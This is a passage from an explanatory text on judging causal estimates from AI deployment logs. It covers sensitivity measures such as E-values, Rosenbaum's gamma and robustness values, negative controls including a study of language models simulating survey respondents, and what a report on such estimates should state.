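| Adjusted for the label that is right 80% of the time | 1.93 | 3.3 |
| Adjusted for true difficulty | 1.18 | 1.6 |

The most biased estimate has the highest E-value, because the E-value depends only on the size of the ratio. The second estimate's E-value of 3.3 is little reassurance, because among requests labelled easy, truly hard tasks are still about six times as common in the long group as in the short one, and they fail up to five times as often as easy tasks.

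### Rosenbaum's gamma and the robustness value

Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ) is a similar measure for matched pairs. Γ = 1 means that which request in a pair has the condition is random. Γ = 2 means that a hidden difference could double the odds that a particular one of them has it. If length had no effect, then among pairs with exactly one failure, the probability that the long request was the one that failed would be at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst raises Γ until confounding and chance together could explain the result.

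In the 2,500 pairs matched on true difficulty, only the long request failed in 262 pairs and only the short one in 212. A one-sided test at the 5% level stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.06. Matching on the 80% label, and using each request at most once, gives 3,500 pairs with expected counts of 503 and 235. That result stays significant until Γ reaches about 1.9, so the wrong estimate again appears more robust to hidden bias than the right one.

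Kireyev treats a Γ of at least 3 as strong, but no fixed threshold suits every log. In the running example, difficulty multiplies the odds of a long input by 9.3, since hard tasks have 3,500 long requests and 1,000 short ones, while easy tasks have 1,500 long and 4,000 short. The multiplier is the same among requests with the same 80% label. A confounder this strong may still not overturn a result with a Γ of 3, because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which the hidden difference also almost determines which request fails.

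For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett proposed the robustness value in 2020. It is the share of the leftover variation in both the condition and the outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

where f² is the squared t-statistic for the condition divided by the regression's degrees of freedom. For the crude regression in the running example, f² is 0.0239 and the robustness value is 14%.

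Difficulty explains 25% of the variation in length but only 4.5% of the leftover variation in failure. The second share is small because most hard tasks succeed and some easy ones fail, so much of the variation is chance. Difficulty still accounts for 8 of the 10 points, because the bias depends on both shares together. An analyst who saw only that 4.5% is well below 14% could wrongly dismiss it. The analyst should therefore calculate both shares for a measured confounder, such as domain, and then ask whether hidden difficulty could be several times stronger than that confounder.

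### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, such as one that uses an outcome the condition cannot affect. LaLonde's data allow such a test because training that began after 1975 could not have changed 1975 earnings. When Imbens and Xu used those earnings as the outcome, every method that relied on the surveys showed a large loss, even with the survey that had given nearly the right answer for 1978.

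A failed control is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. To run this test, Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment. The main analysis did adjust for them, so if they were important confounders, omitting them could have produced the false loss. Their data on Massachusetts lottery players, which included six years of earnings before the draw, passed a similar test.

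To check for bias, an analyst of a deployment log could look at an earlier short request from the same project. If each project in the running example is either easy or hard throughout, the earlier short requests would fail 15.2% of the time in projects that later had a long input and 7.2% in projects that later had another short one. The later input cannot have caused this 8-point gap. The gap would overstate the bias if earlier failures led users to write longer requests.

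The other kind of negative control uses a condition that cannot affect failure. In Cabrera and colleagues' mathematics study, one such condition was the length of written solutions that the models never saw. This length correlated with failure, which was a sign of confounding.

*The Illusion of Intervention* applies negative controls to simulated users. In one test, the researchers gave language models an age and sex to act out, then showed them a statement either for or against making border enforcement a priority. They then asked about race, citizenship and political party, each in a separate copy of the conversation. Reading a statement cannot change a real person's race, so the answers should have had the same distribution after either statement.

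The researchers measured the difference with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share after statement 1 − share after statement 2|

If 60% of simulated people chose one of two answers after the first statement and 50% chose it after the second, the distance would be 0.10. Random variation alone keeps the measured distance above zero, but the researchers found substantial differences for most models, which suggests that the two statements produced different simulated populations.

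They then added more details to each simulated person, keeping them the same for both statements. Region, income, education and marital status at first increased the difference for some models, while immigration-related details later reduced it.

The choice of control also mattered. In a test about book recommendations, questions about demographics barely revealed any drift for some models, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details. Another control asked whether the person had already heard of the book, but discussing the book could change that answer. The immigration test also used opinions on terrorism as a control, and a statement about border security might change a real person's opinion on terrorism. A shift in reported race is therefore better evidence of a problem than a shift in those opinions. To check an estimate of the effect of input length,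 a good control has to depend on task difficulty but not on length. A control that depends on neither will reveal no problem, however biased the estimate is.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge an adjusted estimate only if the analyst explains how they got it and what could overturn it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact change in the condition, the requests it applies to and the standard for failure |
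| Causal diagram | The features used for adjustment, those left out as mediators or colliders, and the confounders missing from the log |
| Exclusions | How many requests each filter, opt-out or missing label removed, both with and without the condition |
| Overlap | How many requests had no comparable counterpart, and the effective sample size |
| Sensitivity | How strong a hidden confounder would have to be, next to the strength of a known one |
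| Randomized check | The requests tested, the result and its margin of error, or the fact that nobody ran a test |

The sensitivity analysis should address the main threat to the estimate. In the running example, an analyst could report that the adjusted estimate is 7.7 points if the difficulty label is always right, 4.6 if it is right 85% of the time and 2 if it is right 80% of the time. This is more informative to an operator than an E-value, because the operator can check a random sample of labels to see which figure to believe.

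An operator who studies many conditions or customers may be able to test only some. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 2,226 advertising experiments to predict the effects of campaigns that had no experiment. The model could use biased measures, such as purchases after a click, because the experiments showed how those measures related to the true effect. On campaigns outside the training data, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in effect per dollar, compared with 19% for the usual industry count of purchases after a click.

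The same approach could calibrate log estimates of AI failures, but it needs many experiments. The advertising model explained only 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments. Its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when predicting effects for a year missing from its training data. An operator whose AI models change every few months would have to keep running new experiments.
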